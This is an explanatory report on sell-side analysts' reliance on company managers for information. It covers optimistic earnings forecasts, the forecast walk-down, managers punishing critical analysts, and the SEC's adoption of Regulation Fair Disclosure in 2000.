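# Sell-Side Analysts' Dependence on Company Managers and Regulation Fair Disclosure

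## Sell-side analysts and their need for company managers

Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and investment banks and publish research on listed companies for investors. They estimate what a company will earn and what its shares are worth, and advise clients to buy, hold or sell. The company's managers have much of the information analysts want, and can take an analyst's call or ignore it. In October 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used Regulation Fair Disclosure to limit what managers may tell analysts in private. Researchers have years of analysts' dated, numerical judgments from before and after the rule changed how analysts depended on managers.

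### The job and who pays for it

The "buy side" consists of the mutual funds, pension funds and other institutions that invest money, many of which employ their own analysts. Sell-side analysts write for those institutions and for their brokers' smaller clients. *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity* (Shorter 2003), a report for the US Congress, describes how this audience widened in the 1990s, when the number of small investors grew and financial television and the internet carried analysts' ratings to many people who were not clients.

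Clients seldom pay for research reports directly. A fund reads research from many brokers and rewards the brokers it finds useful by sending them its trades, on which they earn commissions. This arrangement paid well while the New York Stock Exchange required its members to charge fixed commissions. The exchange dropped that requirement in the mid-1970s, brokers began to compete on price, and commissions fell. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, research reports then stopped paying for themselves, and the big money was in investment banking, which included selling companies' new shares to investors (underwriting) and advising on deals. Analysts increasingly helped to win that work.

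What determined an analyst's pay was mostly guesswork until Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, obtained a leading Wall Street bank's pay records for 1988 to 2005. Median pay there, in 2005 dollars, rose from $397,675 in 1994 to $1,148,435 in 2001, then fell to $647,500 in 2005. Nearly all of the swing came from bonuses, which made up 46% of pay in 1990 and 84% in 2002. Analysts ranked as "All-Stars" in *Institutional Investor*'s annual poll of funds earned 61% more than unranked colleagues, other things equal. Analysts also earned about 7% more for each million dollars of underwriting fees the bank earned from companies they covered. The All-Star premium disappeared once Groysberg and colleagues controlled for the funds' underlying votes, which closely resemble the votes funds use to divide their commissions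 among brokers, so the bank was in effect paying analysts for client approval.

Analysts earned nothing extra for accurate forecasts, but those with unusually large errors were more likely to leave for a lesser bank or disappear from the forecast database. This complicates the usual account of access, in which a manager's hint improves the forecast and the better forecast raises the bonus. At this bank, a helpful manager probably helped an analyst in other ways, by keeping her from making the kind of error that ends a job and by giving her something to tell the clients who voted. Records from a second bank and interviews at eleven banks were consistent with these findings, though Groysberg and colleagues warn against applying them to smaller brokers.

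### Recommendations, forecasts and accuracy

A recommendation is an analyst's published rating of a share, usually on a five-step scale of strong buy, buy, hold, sell and strong sell. Analysts rarely used the lowest ratings. On 1 November 1999, 70.1% of recommendations were buys and only 0.8% were sells, according to data from the firm First Call cited by McGough (1999) in *Analyst's Bearish Calls Land Him in Doghouse*. Managers therefore took even a downgrade from buy to hold as criticism.

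An earnings forecast is a prediction of a company's profit per share for a quarter or year. Suppose five analysts forecast a company's quarterly profit, and their average forecast, called the consensus, is $1.04 a share. The company then reports $1.00.

| Analyst | Forecast | Compared with the reported $1.00 | Compared with the consensus of $1.04 | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.12 | 12 cents above | 8 cents above | 5th |
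| B | $1.08 | 8 cents above | 4 cents above | 4th |
| C | $1.03 | 3 cents above | 1 cent below | 2nd |
| D | $1.01 | 1 cent above | 3 cents below | 1st |
| E | $0.96 | 4 cents below | 8 cents below | 3rd |

A forecast is optimistic if it exceeds the profit that the company later reports, so A, B, C and D were all optimistic. Some researchers instead compare forecasts with the consensus. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) does so for both forecasts and recommendations, and by that measure only A and B were optimistic. Comparison with the consensus identifies analysts who are more optimistic than their colleagues, but it cannot detect a bias that all analysts share.

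Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that managers like high recommendations but tend to steer earnings forecasts down shortly before results, so that the company can beat them. An analyst who wanted to please managers would therefore rate the share a strong buy but, late in the quarter, forecast slightly lower earnings than she expected.

Relative forecast accuracy is the ranking in the last column. It depends on the size of the error, regardless of whether the forecast was too high or too low, so E ranks above A and B despite being too pessimistic. It compares analysts who cover the same company over the same period, because some companies are harder to predict and a quarter that everyone forecast badly should not count against any one analyst.

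The measure is useful because outsiders cannot listen to private calls. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, assume that an analyst who gets more information from managers will rise in the accuracy ranking and one who gets less will fall. Suppose D downgrades the share. Next quarter the company again earns $1.00, the others repeat their old forecasts, and D forecasts $1.09, dropping from first to fourth. Managers may have stopped returning D's calls, or D may have lost interest in the company. One case cannot show which, so the inference requires a great many analysts.

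### What managers can give and withhold

Reading a company's accounts is only part of an analyst's work. In *Enhancing Analyst Independence and Improving Disclosure to Investors*, Bowman (2002), the head of the analysts' professional association, testified to the US Senate that analysts also have to question managers outside the regular conference calls. Time on those calls is short, and an analyst who has spotted something will not want to reveal it to competitors by asking about it there.

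In the 1990s, analysts could get much more than clarification from private contact with managers. Levitt (1999), then chairman of the SEC, complained in his October speech *Quality Information* that analysts built their own models but relied heavily on company guidance. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (1999), the proposal that led to the rule, described analysts seeking "comfort" for their forecasts, meaning a manager's reassurance that a number was about right. Some companies went further and gave chosen analysts advance notice of quarterly sales or profits. The business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton described how an analyst could talk privately with an executive, then tell his firm's traders to buy or sell on news that the public would not hear for days.

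Managers also appear at investor conferences hosted by brokers, which Bilney (2015), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, describes as events designed for select clients. The bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied recorded such marketing work when it evaluated its analysts, who in 2005 averaged 140 one-on-one client meetings and eight corporate marketing events each. An analyst whom managers dislike has less to offer clients at these meetings and events.

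*Walls come tumbling down* (1999), an article in the investor-relations trade magazine IR Impact, reported that many investors regarded analysts at firms with extensive corporate relationships as better connected, and would accept some upward bias in return.

Managers who wanted to punish an analyst had several ways to do it. Matsumoto, in a University of Washington release about her research, lists barring analysts from meetings, refusing to return calls, cancelling meetings already in the diary and declining to answer questions on conference calls. Bowman thought this quiet "blackballing" more insidious than open complaint. Some recorded cases:

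- Michael Mayo, a banking analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston, cut his rating on Mellon Bank to hold. The bank withdrew his invitation to a dinner for analysts and, when he asked why, told him that he had not been "supportive" enough.
- Paul Schlesinger of the broker Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette said that FDX, the parent of Federal Express, tried to keep him out of an analysts' meeting in spring 1999 after he wrote critical reports. MacDonald (1999), in *Wall Street Analysts Run Risk Of Suits for Negative Reports*, reports that he complained by letter to Levitt, and that the company later put him back on its communications list. FDX said that its policy was to give analysts complete and timely information.
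- Stephen Jacobs of U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray told CFO that, after a negative report, he needed "a few weeks of constant effort" to get a call back about a company's next press release. He would not name the company.

Most of these accounts come from the excluded analysts themselves. The SEC quoted a broader survey from the business press, in which nearly a third of 272 large US companies said they would reduce communication and access after a sell recommendation. These were stated intentions, and most of the companies did not express them. Mayo's experience varied. In May 1999 he told investors to sell four big banks, and he later described all four to McGough as polite and accessible, if a bit frosty. But one bank's chief executive had refused to speak to him for several years.

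### The dismissal of Marvin Roffman

Some companies put pressure on the analyst's employer instead. Marvin Roffman had covered the casino industry in his 16 years at Janney Montgomery Scott, a Philadelphia broker. Early in 1990 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, which was about to open in Atlantic City, had poor prospects. He recalled in MPR News' *The analyst who gambled and took on Trump* (2016) that he had expected strong business at first, but "when the cold winds of October came, it wasn't going to make it." Trump faxed Roffman's boss, threatening a major lawsuit unless the firm dismissed Roffman or apologised publicly.

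Roffman signed an apology that the firm had written. Trump then wanted the letter to say that the Taj Mahal would succeed. Roffman refused, and the firm fired him that March. Janney said that it fired him for breaking company policies, not for his negative comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Analyst Fired After Trump Critique*. The newspaper's follow-up a year later, *Brokerage Told to Pay Fired Analyst $750,000*, adds that the firm had also cited his retraction of the apology when it fired him. A New York Stock Exchange arbitration panel ordered the firm to pay him the $750,000 and gave no reasons. By then Trump had agreed with his creditors to place the Taj Mahal in bankruptcy. Roffman also sued Trump for defamation, and the two settled in June 1991 on confidential terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* column (1991).

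Trump threatened to sue, and the broker fired Roffman as Trump had demanded. The case shows how exposed a critic could be, but nobody needed to cut off Roffman's access, so it is weak evidence on whether analysts shade their views to keep managers talking. Schlesinger's far less famous quarrel with FDX is closer to that problem.

### Other reasons for favourable research

Measuring the effect of access requires separating it from several other factors that push research in the same direction.

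Investment banking is the best-known reason analysts need company managers. A company choosing an underwriter is unlikely to pick a bank whose analyst recommends selling its shares. In 1990 the *Wall Street Journal* published a memo, quoted by IR Impact, in which a Morgan Stanley executive set out a policy of no "negative or controversial comments about our clients". Morgan Stanley said it had never adopted the memo. Comparing analysts whose bank has underwritten a company's shares with analysts whose bank has not is a difficult test of this influence because, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar note, the analyst may have sincerely liked the company first, and her enthusiasm may have encouraged the bank to take on the business.

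Trading commissions also give brokers a reason to prefer optimistic research. According to a Stanford University release on research by McNichols and O'Brien, any investor might act on a buy recommendation, but a sell recommendation mainly interests the smaller group who already own the share. This incentive would exist even for a broker that had no banking arm and did not fear managers.

Clients may also want favorable coverage, since funds that hold a stock dislike seeing an analyst downgrade it. After Mayo's call on the banks, the head trader at one fund group enlarged his photograph, wrote "WANTED" across it and pinned it to her bulletin board. Mayo fell from first to second among regional-bank analysts in the *Institutional Investor* poll and blamed a backlash from big investors, though some of them thought he had made the call to attract votes. Because All-Star status is valuable, clients'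 disapproval could cost an analyst money even if she kept her access to managers.

Selection can also bias forecasts upward, even when analysts are honest. Bowman told the Senate that brokers ask analysts to find attractive companies, and that the unattractive ones never get a report. Analysts can also drop a company they have come to dislike. If E, the pessimist in the table, stopped covering the company, the consensus would rise from $1.04 to $1.06 even though no one had changed a forecast. Following the same analyst and company over time helps with this problem, but it misses the analysts who have left.

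Researchers have examined whether, to keep managers talking to them, analysts write more favourable reports than they believe are warranted, and whether managers tell more to analysts who do this. Either could be true without the other. Managers might punish critics who keep criticising them anyway, or analysts might soften their reports for fear of a punishment that rarely comes.

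## Before 2000: optimistic forecasts and access to managers

Earnings forecasts are the easiest of an analyst's judgments to check, because the company eventually reports its actual earnings. Eames and Glover (2017), in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, compared forecasts with reported earnings for US companies. Between 1984 and 1996, the consensus forecast late in a quarter was too high by an average of 0.1% of the share price, or about 4 cents on a $40 share. The median error was zero, so forecasts were too low about as often as too high, but the overestimates were larger. Some explanations for this pattern involve analysts flattering managers, while others involve no dishonesty.

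### Optimism as a favour

Francis and Philbrick proposed the flattery explanation in 1993, and researchers now call it the management relations hypothesis. As Eames and Glover summarise it, an analyst publishes a higher earnings forecast than she believes in to make up for an unfavourable recommendation and stay on good terms with managers. She hopes to gain access to their private information, or at least to lose less of it. For example, an analyst who feels obliged to rate a share "hold" might add two cents to her forecast to placate managers.

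Outsiders cannot see an analyst's true expectation or a manager's response to a forecast, so Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998) looked for indirect evidence that analysts trade optimism for access. They reasoned that a manager's private information is most valuable when public information is a poor guide to future earnings. An analyst can forecast a water utility's profit from its past accounts, but has much more need to talk to the managers of a young software company. If optimism helps analysts gain access, they should be most optimistic about the companies that are hardest to predict.

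Das and colleagues measured the average error over five years in annual forecasts from Value Line, a publisher of investment research. They judged how predictable each company was using statistical models of its past profits and Value Line's own rating. On both measures, analysts were more optimistic about the less predictable companies. Ackert and Athanassakos had reported a similar result in 1997, using disagreement among analysts to measure uncertainty. But Das and colleagues assumed that optimism improves access to managers and tested only a consequence of that assumption. Any other cause of optimism that is stronger at unpredictable companies would fit their results equally well.

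In 2003, Eames and Glover suggested that the level of profit might explain the apparent link between hard-to-predict earnings and optimistic forecasts. Suppose an honest analyst forecasts $1.00 a share for a company that might earn anything from 60 cents to $1.40. Her forecast will look optimistic if the company earns 60 cents and pessimistic if it earns $1.40. Forecasts therefore tend to look too high when profits turn out low, and companies with extreme profits are also the hardest to predict. When Eames and Glover allowed for the level of profit, they found no significant link between predictability and optimism in Value Line's forecasts.

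Gu objected to this correction in 2004, arguing that reported profit is what the analyst is trying to forecast, so researchers should not hold it constant when they explain her errors. He suggested using the level of the forecast instead, which she knows at the time. Eames and Glover tried this in their later paper, on quarterly forecasts by brokers' analysts from 1984 to 1996, and still found a link between unpredictability and optimism. The link reversed when they switched to Value Line's predictability rating. This is weak support for the hypothesis, since the direction of the link depends on how predictability is measured.

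### When a biased forecast is more accurate

Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that an analyst can please managers and be accurate at the same time. In his model, the analyst wants to minimise her squared error, which penalises large misses far more heavily than small ones. Managers give better information to optimistic analysts, and better information reduces error. Up to a point, she can therefore become more accurate by publishing a forecast she believes is too high.

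In a simplified example with invented numbers, an analyst without help from managers makes forecasts that are right on average but typically miss by 4 cents, so her expected squared error is 4 × 4 = 16. Adding b cents to every forecast increases that error by b². But if each added cent also persuades managers to tell her enough to remove 4 from the original 16, her total expected squared error is b² + 16 − 4b.

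| Cents added (b) | Error from the added cents (b²) | Error left after managers' help (16 − 4b) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The total is lowest at b = 2, where it is 12, compared with 16 without bias. The first cent of bias adds very little to the total, and the information gained lowers it by much more. At four cents, the bias adds as much as the information removes, and the total is back to 16. The total can also be written as (b − 2)² + 12, which cannot fall below 12.

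Das and colleagues tested the prediction that analysts are more optimistic about less predictable companies. At such a company, an analyst might start with a squared error of 36 and remove 6 with each cent of optimism. Her best choice is then 3 cents, which brings the total down to 27 after adding the squared bias of 9. If managers had nothing private to offer, her best choice would be no bias at all, so a ban on private disclosure should reduce optimism if the theory is right. If managers rewarded low forecasts instead, her best choice would be to forecast too low.

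A client who knew the analyst's habit could subtract the 2 cents and reduce the squared error to 8, half that of the analyst who spoke to nobody. A client who did not know would get a smaller error than before, but it would be consistently biased upward, and the client would tend to pay too much for the share. There is some evidence of a similar divide among readers of recommendations. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found in trading records that large investors allowed for the upward slant in analysts' ratings while small investors did not.

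Lim reported that individual analysts' forecasts fitted his predictions, including more optimism where earnings were uncertain. Eames and Glover repeated his test and found the same link between uncertainty and optimism for his own years, 1984 to 1996, but for 1997 to 2000 it was indistinguishable from zero. Congress had meanwhile passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which made it safer for companies to publish forecasts, and many more began to do so. Regulation FD cannot have removed the link, which had disappeared before the rule took effect in October 2000.

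Eames and Glover also doubted Lim's measure of uncertainty, the part of a share's weekly price movement that the wider market did not explain. Prices can move for reasons that have little to do with next quarter's profit. When they used Value Line's rating instead, or controlled for the level of earnings, they mostly found that analysts were more *pessimistic* late in the quarter about companies that were hard to predict. They explain this by saying that analysts with little else to go on follow managers' guidance, and that managers guide them down to a number the company can beat. Such an analyst depends on managers as much as Lim's analyst does, but she may believe what they tell her rather than shade her forecast.

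Trying to be accurate can also make analysts optimistic, even without any influence from managers. *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?* discusses research in which analysts try to minimise their average miss, counting each cent equally, at companies whose profits are skewed. Suppose a company earns $1.00 in four years out of five and nothing in the fifth, so its average profit is 80 cents. An analyst who forecasts 80 cents every year misses by 32 cents on average, while one who forecasts $1.00 misses by 20. The second analyst is more accurate, but her forecasts are 20 cents too high on average. Occasional large disappointments would produce the pattern Eames and Glover found for 1984 to 1996, when the median error was zero but forecasts were too high on average. If unpredictable companies have bigger disappointments, as seems likely, this would also explain some of the optimism that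 Das and colleagues attributed to access.

### The walk-down

When results are near, managers prefer a forecast they can beat. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki argued in 2004 that managers want a high forecast earlier in the year, and called the decline from the high forecast to the beatable one the walk-down. One reason for the walk-down is that executives want to sell some of their own shares at a good price.

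Companies usually let executives sell shares only after an earnings announcement, to avoid suspicion of insider trading. Suppose a company reports its annual results each February. Analysts then publish forecasts for the new year, and high forecasts support the share price while executives are selling. Over the following months the forecasts come down. Next February the company reports earnings of $1.00 a share against a final forecast of 98 cents, investors are pleased, and the executives can sell again. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn found in 2002 that, among companies whose early forecasts had been equally wrong, those that met or beat the latest forecast had higher share returns.

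An analyst who stays optimistic until the earnings announcement does not help managers, because her high forecast makes them more likely to disappoint investors on the day that matters most to them.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, tested whether individual analysts gained from following this sequence. They used forecasts from the commercial database IBES for January 1983 to June 2000, and ended there because Regulation FD took effect that October. Their annual sample had up to 228,904 observations, each covering one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year, from 7,871 analysts. Their quarterly sample had 114,075 observations.

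For each observation, they compared the analyst's first and last forecasts for the year with the profit the company later reported. The first forecast had to come in the first half of the period between two annual announcements, and the last in the second half. They counted an exactly correct forecast as pessimistic because the company had met it. This gave four patterns, shown here with invented forecasts for a company that earns $1.00.

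| Pattern | Example | Share of annual observations | Accuracy score compared with the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, then pessimistic (walk-down) | $1.10, then $0.98 | 26.0% | 5.1 points higher |
| Optimistic throughout | $1.10, then $1.04 | 34.3% | 3.1 points lower |
| Pessimistic throughout | $0.92, then $0.97 | 30.6% | No significant difference |
| Pessimistic, then optimistic | $0.92, then $1.03 | 9.1% | (comparison group) |

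The accuracy score turns an analyst's rank into a number between 0 and 100:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

The most accurate analyst of a company gets 100 and the least accurate gets 0. In the earlier example of five analysts, D would score 100, C 75, E 50, B 25 and A 0. Rank depends only on the last forecast.

Analysts who walked their forecasts down scored 6.53 points higher on accuracy than the other analysts as a group. The average observation came from a company that 21 analysts followed, where one rank is worth 5 points, so the advantage was about one and a third places. Ke and Yu controlled for the analyst's broker, the year, her experience with the company, the number of companies she covered, how far her first forecast was from the consensus, and how late she made her last one. In the quarterly sample the advantage was 10.74 points. Analysts who stayed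 optimistic throughout were less accurate than those with any other pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of Francis and Philbrick's hypothesis.

Ke and Yu then looked at jobs, counting an analyst as "fired" if she moved from a broker with at least 25 analysts to a smaller one, or left the database for good. By this definition, brokers fired 15% of analysts in an average year. Analysts who walked down their forecasts at more of their companies were less likely to be fired. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pattern, roughly the difference between showing it at a quarter of one's companies and at half, lowered the chance by 0.99 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy lowered it by 3.91 points. This comparison slightly understates how much the walk-down helped, because analysts who showed the pattern also tended to be more accurate, and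 the estimate holds accuracy constant.

If managers reward the walk-down because they want to sell shares, the benefit should be larger at companies whose executives sell heavily. It should also be larger where profits are hard to predict and a hint is more useful. Ke and Yu found both effects in the annual sample. For analysts who covered companies of both kinds, the chance of being fired fell by 1.45 percentage points instead of 0.99.

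Ke and Yu also compared brokers that regularly led share offerings with brokers that had earned nothing from investment banking between 1980 and 2002. The benefits of the walk-down were no stronger for analysts at the brokers that led offerings, so the wish to win underwriting business cannot be the whole explanation. Ke and Yu accept that it may explain part of the result for those analysts.

### What the pattern leaves unproved

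Ke and Yu inferred access from forecast accuracy, without observing any calls, meetings or hints from managers. Some of the accuracy advantage they found is hard to interpret because they used each analyst's last forecast both to classify her and to measure her accuracy. If a company earns $1.00 a share, an analyst who starts at $1.10 and ends at 99 cents counts as having walked her forecast down, while one who starts at $1.10 and ends at $1.05 counts as optimistic throughout. The walk-down group therefore consists of analysts who revised far enough, and they would rank as more accurate than the others even if managers had told them nothing.

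Two findings suggest this is not the whole explanation. Analysts who moved from pessimism to optimism also crossed the true figure, but they scored 5 points lower than those who crossed it in the other direction. Controlling for the accuracy of the first forecast did not change the result.

Using the following year's accuracy avoids the overlap altogether. An analyst who had walked down her forecasts at every company she covered scored about 1 point higher the next year than one who had done so at none, which is a fifth of a rank among 21 analysts. In the quarterly sample the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. These estimates hold the current year's accuracy constant, so they may leave out some of what access gave her. They are still far below 6.53, and they are the better guide to whether she had gained a lasting relationship with managers.

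The tests on executives' share sales gave mixed results. The accuracy advantage was 7.6 points at companies where executives were selling heavily and profits were especially hard to predict, but it was still 6.1 points where neither condition held and managers had the least obvious reason to reward a favourable sequence of forecasts. The effect on jobs fits the theory better. The annual estimate was practically zero for analysts who covered no companies meeting either condition, so the whole benefit came from the kinds of companies where Ke and Yu expected it. But these differences disappeared when they measured share sales and unpredictability on a continuous scale instead of separating out the top quarter.

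Ke and Yu's measure of firing also doesn't separate dismissals from voluntary departures. Only 1.2% of analysts a year moved to a smaller broker, while 13.9% left the database, which happens whether a broker dismisses an analyst or a hedge fund hires her away. More than half of the departures came in the second to fourth years of a career. Ke and Yu acknowledge that they did not know why anyone left, but reply that inaccurate analysts left more often, as one would expect if many departures were involuntary. That fits the pattern of departures that Groysberg and colleagues found at one bank.

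A better-informed analyst could also produce a walk-down without trying to please managers. In the annual sample, 60% of first forecasts were too high, compared with 43% of last ones. An analyst who reads the accounts carefully and talks to suppliers will learn sooner than others that the year is going badly, and will cut her forecast further. If managers then find an extra cent or two in the accounts to beat the consensus, her forecast ends up slightly low. Her forecasts have gone from high to low, but she is accurate and keeps her job.

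The analysts who showed the pattern most often look like strong analysts. They had followed their companies for longer and worked for larger brokers, and 13.3% of them were All-Stars, compared with 10.4% of the rest. Ke and Yu read this as evidence that managers save their favours for influential analysts, since a hint gives no analyst an advantage if everyone receives it. The evidence fits either ability or favours, and forecasts alone cannot show which explanation is right. The favour explanation also requires managers who tell an analyst the likely profit to trust her to publish a final forecast at or below it. Ke and Yu thought this reasonable because managers and analysts dealt with each other so often.

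Chen and Matsumoto took a more direct approach by studying what happened to an analyst just after she issued a downgrade, which managers dislike.

### Honest selection or deliberate distortion

Forecasts could also be optimistic without any exchange of favours. McNichols and O'Brien argued in 1997 that analysts mostly cover companies they like, which could explain why optimism is greater where earnings are hard to predict. Suppose five analysts each form an honest view of two companies that will both earn $1.00, and the two most pessimistic analysts of each company don't publish. If all five forecasts for each company average $1.00, the published ones will average more than that. The excess will probably be larger for the company whose earnings are harder to predict, because analysts' forecasts for it will tend to differ more.

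| | Honest views | Average of all five | Average of the three who publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable company | $0.98, $0.99, $1.00, $1.01, $1.02 | $1.00 | $1.01 |
| Unpredictable company | $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10, $1.20 | $1.00 | $1.10 |

The published consensus is 1 cent too high for the predictable company and 10 cents too high for the other, even though no analyst has deliberately biased a forecast. However, *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) cites a survey of about 30 investment professionals, who blamed analysts' optimism on conflicts of interest more than on selection or wishful thinking.

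Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether analysts' optimism was sincere by comparing the recommendations and annual forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same share on the same day, measuring each against the consensus. An analyst who covers a company because she likes it should be optimistic in both. One who shapes her views to suit her audience should be more optimistic in her recommendation, which pleases managers and attracts small investors, than in her forecast, which managers may want low.

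Among analysts whose bank had not recently underwritten the company's shares, those with more favourable recommendations had, if anything, slightly higher forecasts, as one would expect if they were sincere. Among analysts whose bank had recently underwritten the shares, those with more favourable recommendations had significantly lower forecasts. Selection does not easily explain this, because analysts who liked the company should have given both more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts.

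They then used the gap between the two to identify individual analysts who distorted deliberately, and concluded that more than half did so. But chance alone would put many analysts' recommendations further above the consensus than their forecasts, and analysts who had not shown this gap on one occasion showed it on the next 49% of the time. The better evidence is that those who had shown it did so again 62% of the time. Some of this persistence may be innocent, because an analyst can sincerely believe for a long time that a share is cheap and that the coming year will be poor.

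The gap was equally persistent whether or not the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares, so underwriting was probably not the only motive. But Malmendier and Shanthikumar did not try to separate the other motives, and analysts who wanted to keep managers talking would produce the same gap as analysts who wanted to sell shares to small investors. Their sample also ran from 1994 to 2008, well past the SEC's rule.

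Research on managers' public guidance does separate two of the motives. Feng and McVay (2010), in *Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts*, studied 4,985 pieces of quarterly profit guidance that companies published between 1994 and 2005. Analysts usually move their forecasts part of the way towards this guidance. When the company announced a share offering within the next year, they moved 27% further than usual, whether the guidance was up or down, and the extra weight increased their forecast errors by 40%. The banks whose analysts did this most tended to win the underwriting.

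In Feng and McVay's study, analysts at investment banks gave up accuracy to please managers and win fees for their banks. In Lim's account, by contrast, analysts please managers in order to forecast more accurately. Feng and McVay also studied analysts whose employers did no investment banking. These analysts received the same guidance from the same managers and presumably wanted managers to return their calls just as much, but on average they gave the guidance no extra weight.

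## 2000: the SEC's rule against selective disclosure

Researchers had to infer from published forecasts what managers were telling analysts in private. In the 1990s, it was also unclear whether a manager who gave important news to a favoured analyst was breaking the law.

### The gap in insider trading law

US law required companies to file regular reports and disclose certain events soon after they occurred. Otherwise, as the SEC explained in its 1999 proposal, companies had a good deal of control over when to release news and whom to tell first. A finance chief who knew in early September that the quarter was going badly could wait until October to announce it. If he told one analyst in the meantime, his main legal risk was an insider trading charge.

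The SEC and the lower courts had once read that law broadly. According to the SEC Historical Society's *20th Anniversary of Regulation Fair Disclosure* (2020), the SEC argued from 1961 that traders should have equal access to company information, and a federal appeals court accepted this "parity of information" theory in 1968. Under this theory, a company that tipped off an analyst could be liable.

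The Supreme Court rejected the theory in two cases. In Chiarella v. United States (1980), it held that a person with undisclosed information must reveal it or refrain from trading only if he would otherwise breach a relationship of trust. Dirks v. SEC (1983) concerned an insider who had passed information to an analyst. The Court ruled that the recipient of such a tip may not trade on it if the insider breached his duty to shareholders by giving it, and that the insider breached that duty only if he personally gained. The gain could be money or "a reputational benefit that will translate into future earnings".

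This test is hard to apply to the finance chief. Nobody pays him for the call. He may hope that the analyst will write kindly about the company, which could help his own career, or he may think it is his job to prepare the market for bad news. The SEC would have to prove that he sought a personal benefit. In 1991 it alleged that a company officer, Phillip Stevens, had tipped analysts to protect his reputation, but Stevens settled. The SEC brought very few other cases over disclosures to analysts after Dirks, and many people concluded that the decision gave considerable protection to both company insiders and analysts.

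### Levitt's warnings and the proposal

In a February 1998 speech to securities lawyers, *A Question of Integrity*, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt described a company that drafts a press release with big news and schedules its publication, but tells its favourite analysts first (Levitt, 1998). Heavy trading follows before the public hears the news. Levitt told the lawyers that they could "split hairs" about the law, but that this trading was as wrong as trading by the company's own insiders. He also warned companies against briefing influential analysts in return for "a tangible benefit, such as a positive press spin". Under that wording, friendly coverage is the kind of gain that might satisfy the Dirks test.

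Levitt said he hoped companies would restrain themselves before the SEC had to step in. In a second speech that September, Levitt (1998) complained that most people had been extremely uncomfortable with selective disclosure but few had spoken out. Two other commissioners gave speeches about it in early 1999. The press kept reporting suspected cases, and the SEC later listed about twenty articles, including *Wall Street Journal* stories on how Compaq disclosed problems in its computer business and on a possible leak of weak sales figures at the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch. The SEC added that not all of the reports necessarily involved material information.

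The SEC could have brought test cases and asked the courts to clarify *Dirks*. In its *Written Statement Concerning Regulation Fair Disclosure* (2001), it told Congress that it had preferred to write a rule, which would let the public comment first. It had also argued that a successful fraud case would frighten companies far more than a disclosure rule.

On 15 December 1999 the SEC proposed Regulation FD under its authority to require reports from companies, without treating selective disclosure as fraud. A manager's motive would no longer matter. If he gave an analyst important unpublished information, the company would have to give it to everyone.

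### Fairness and pressure on analysts

The SEC gave two main reasons for the rule. The first was fairness to other investors. An investor who sees a share price fall sharply and learns why only later has lost money to people whose advantage was knowing an executive rather than doing better research. The SEC thought investors who noticed this would lose confidence in the market, and told Congress that if some investors stayed away, companies would have to pay more to raise money.

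The SEC's second reason was that if managers could use information as a "commodity" to win favour, analysts would feel pressure to "shade their analysis" to keep receiving it. Das, Lim and others had been trying to test this idea. Managers might also delay a public announcement so that they had something to offer in private. The SEC was particularly concerned by reports that companies shut analysts who published negative views out of calls and meetings that other analysts could attend.

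The SEC's evidence for this second concern was thin. It cited a 1998 *Business Week* article and a 1996 paper in the *Journal of Investing* as examples of the reports about excluded critics. Its proposal had also quoted the survey of how large companies would treat analysts who issued sell recommendations. None of these sources measured how often analysts changed what they wrote. The SEC also admitted that it could not say how common selective disclosure was, since companies do it in private.

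A rule requiring simultaneous release would directly address analysts' head start over outside investors. Its effect on managers' ability to pressure critical analysts was less certain. The SEC expected managers to have less to threaten critics with once they could no longer give favoured analysts important news, but it did not propose requiring them to treat critical and favourable analysts alike.

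### Nearly 6,000 letters

The SEC asked for comments by 29 March 2000, then extended the deadline to 28 April (SEC 2000). It received nearly 6,000 letters, most of them from individual investors, nearly all of whom supported the rule. Womack (1999) wrote four days after the proposal that giving news to a favoured analyst or fund manager first was "tantamount to the same thing" as illegal insider trading. In an e-mail published by the SEC (2000), Kevin Collins of Rough and Ready, California, asked the agency to give small investors "more credit for brains" than the securities industry did.

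Some investors also linked the practice to the scarcity of sell ratings. They argued that analysts feared losing private information if they criticised a company, and that a ban would make analysts' research more objective. The letters are good evidence that investors resented selective disclosure, but they contain little more than suspicion that it biased analysts.

The main opponent was the Securities Industry Association (2000), whose members included more than 740 securities firms. In a preliminary letter in February, it called the rule a "chokepoint" that would discourage companies from disclosing important information. It also argued that if everyone had to receive information at the same time, nobody would have a reason to look for it.

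In a much longer letter in April, the Securities Industry Association (2000) explained why it expected companies to say less. Managers would have to decide whether an answer was material while an analyst waited on the line, and they might know the answer without knowing how important investors would find it. An experienced analyst's question could itself suggest that the answer mattered, and a manager who broke off to consult a lawyer would also give the analyst a hint. The association expected many managers to avoid the problem by ending private conversations with analysts.

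It also defended those conversations as a way of finding bad news. An analyst working alone could ask a series of questions over weeks, notice that a manager sounded less confident than before, and compare his answers with those of a competitor. On an open call, each analyst might get one question and a short follow-up, and would be reluctant to use it on her best idea because rival analysts would be listening. The association compared such calls to a presidential news conference.

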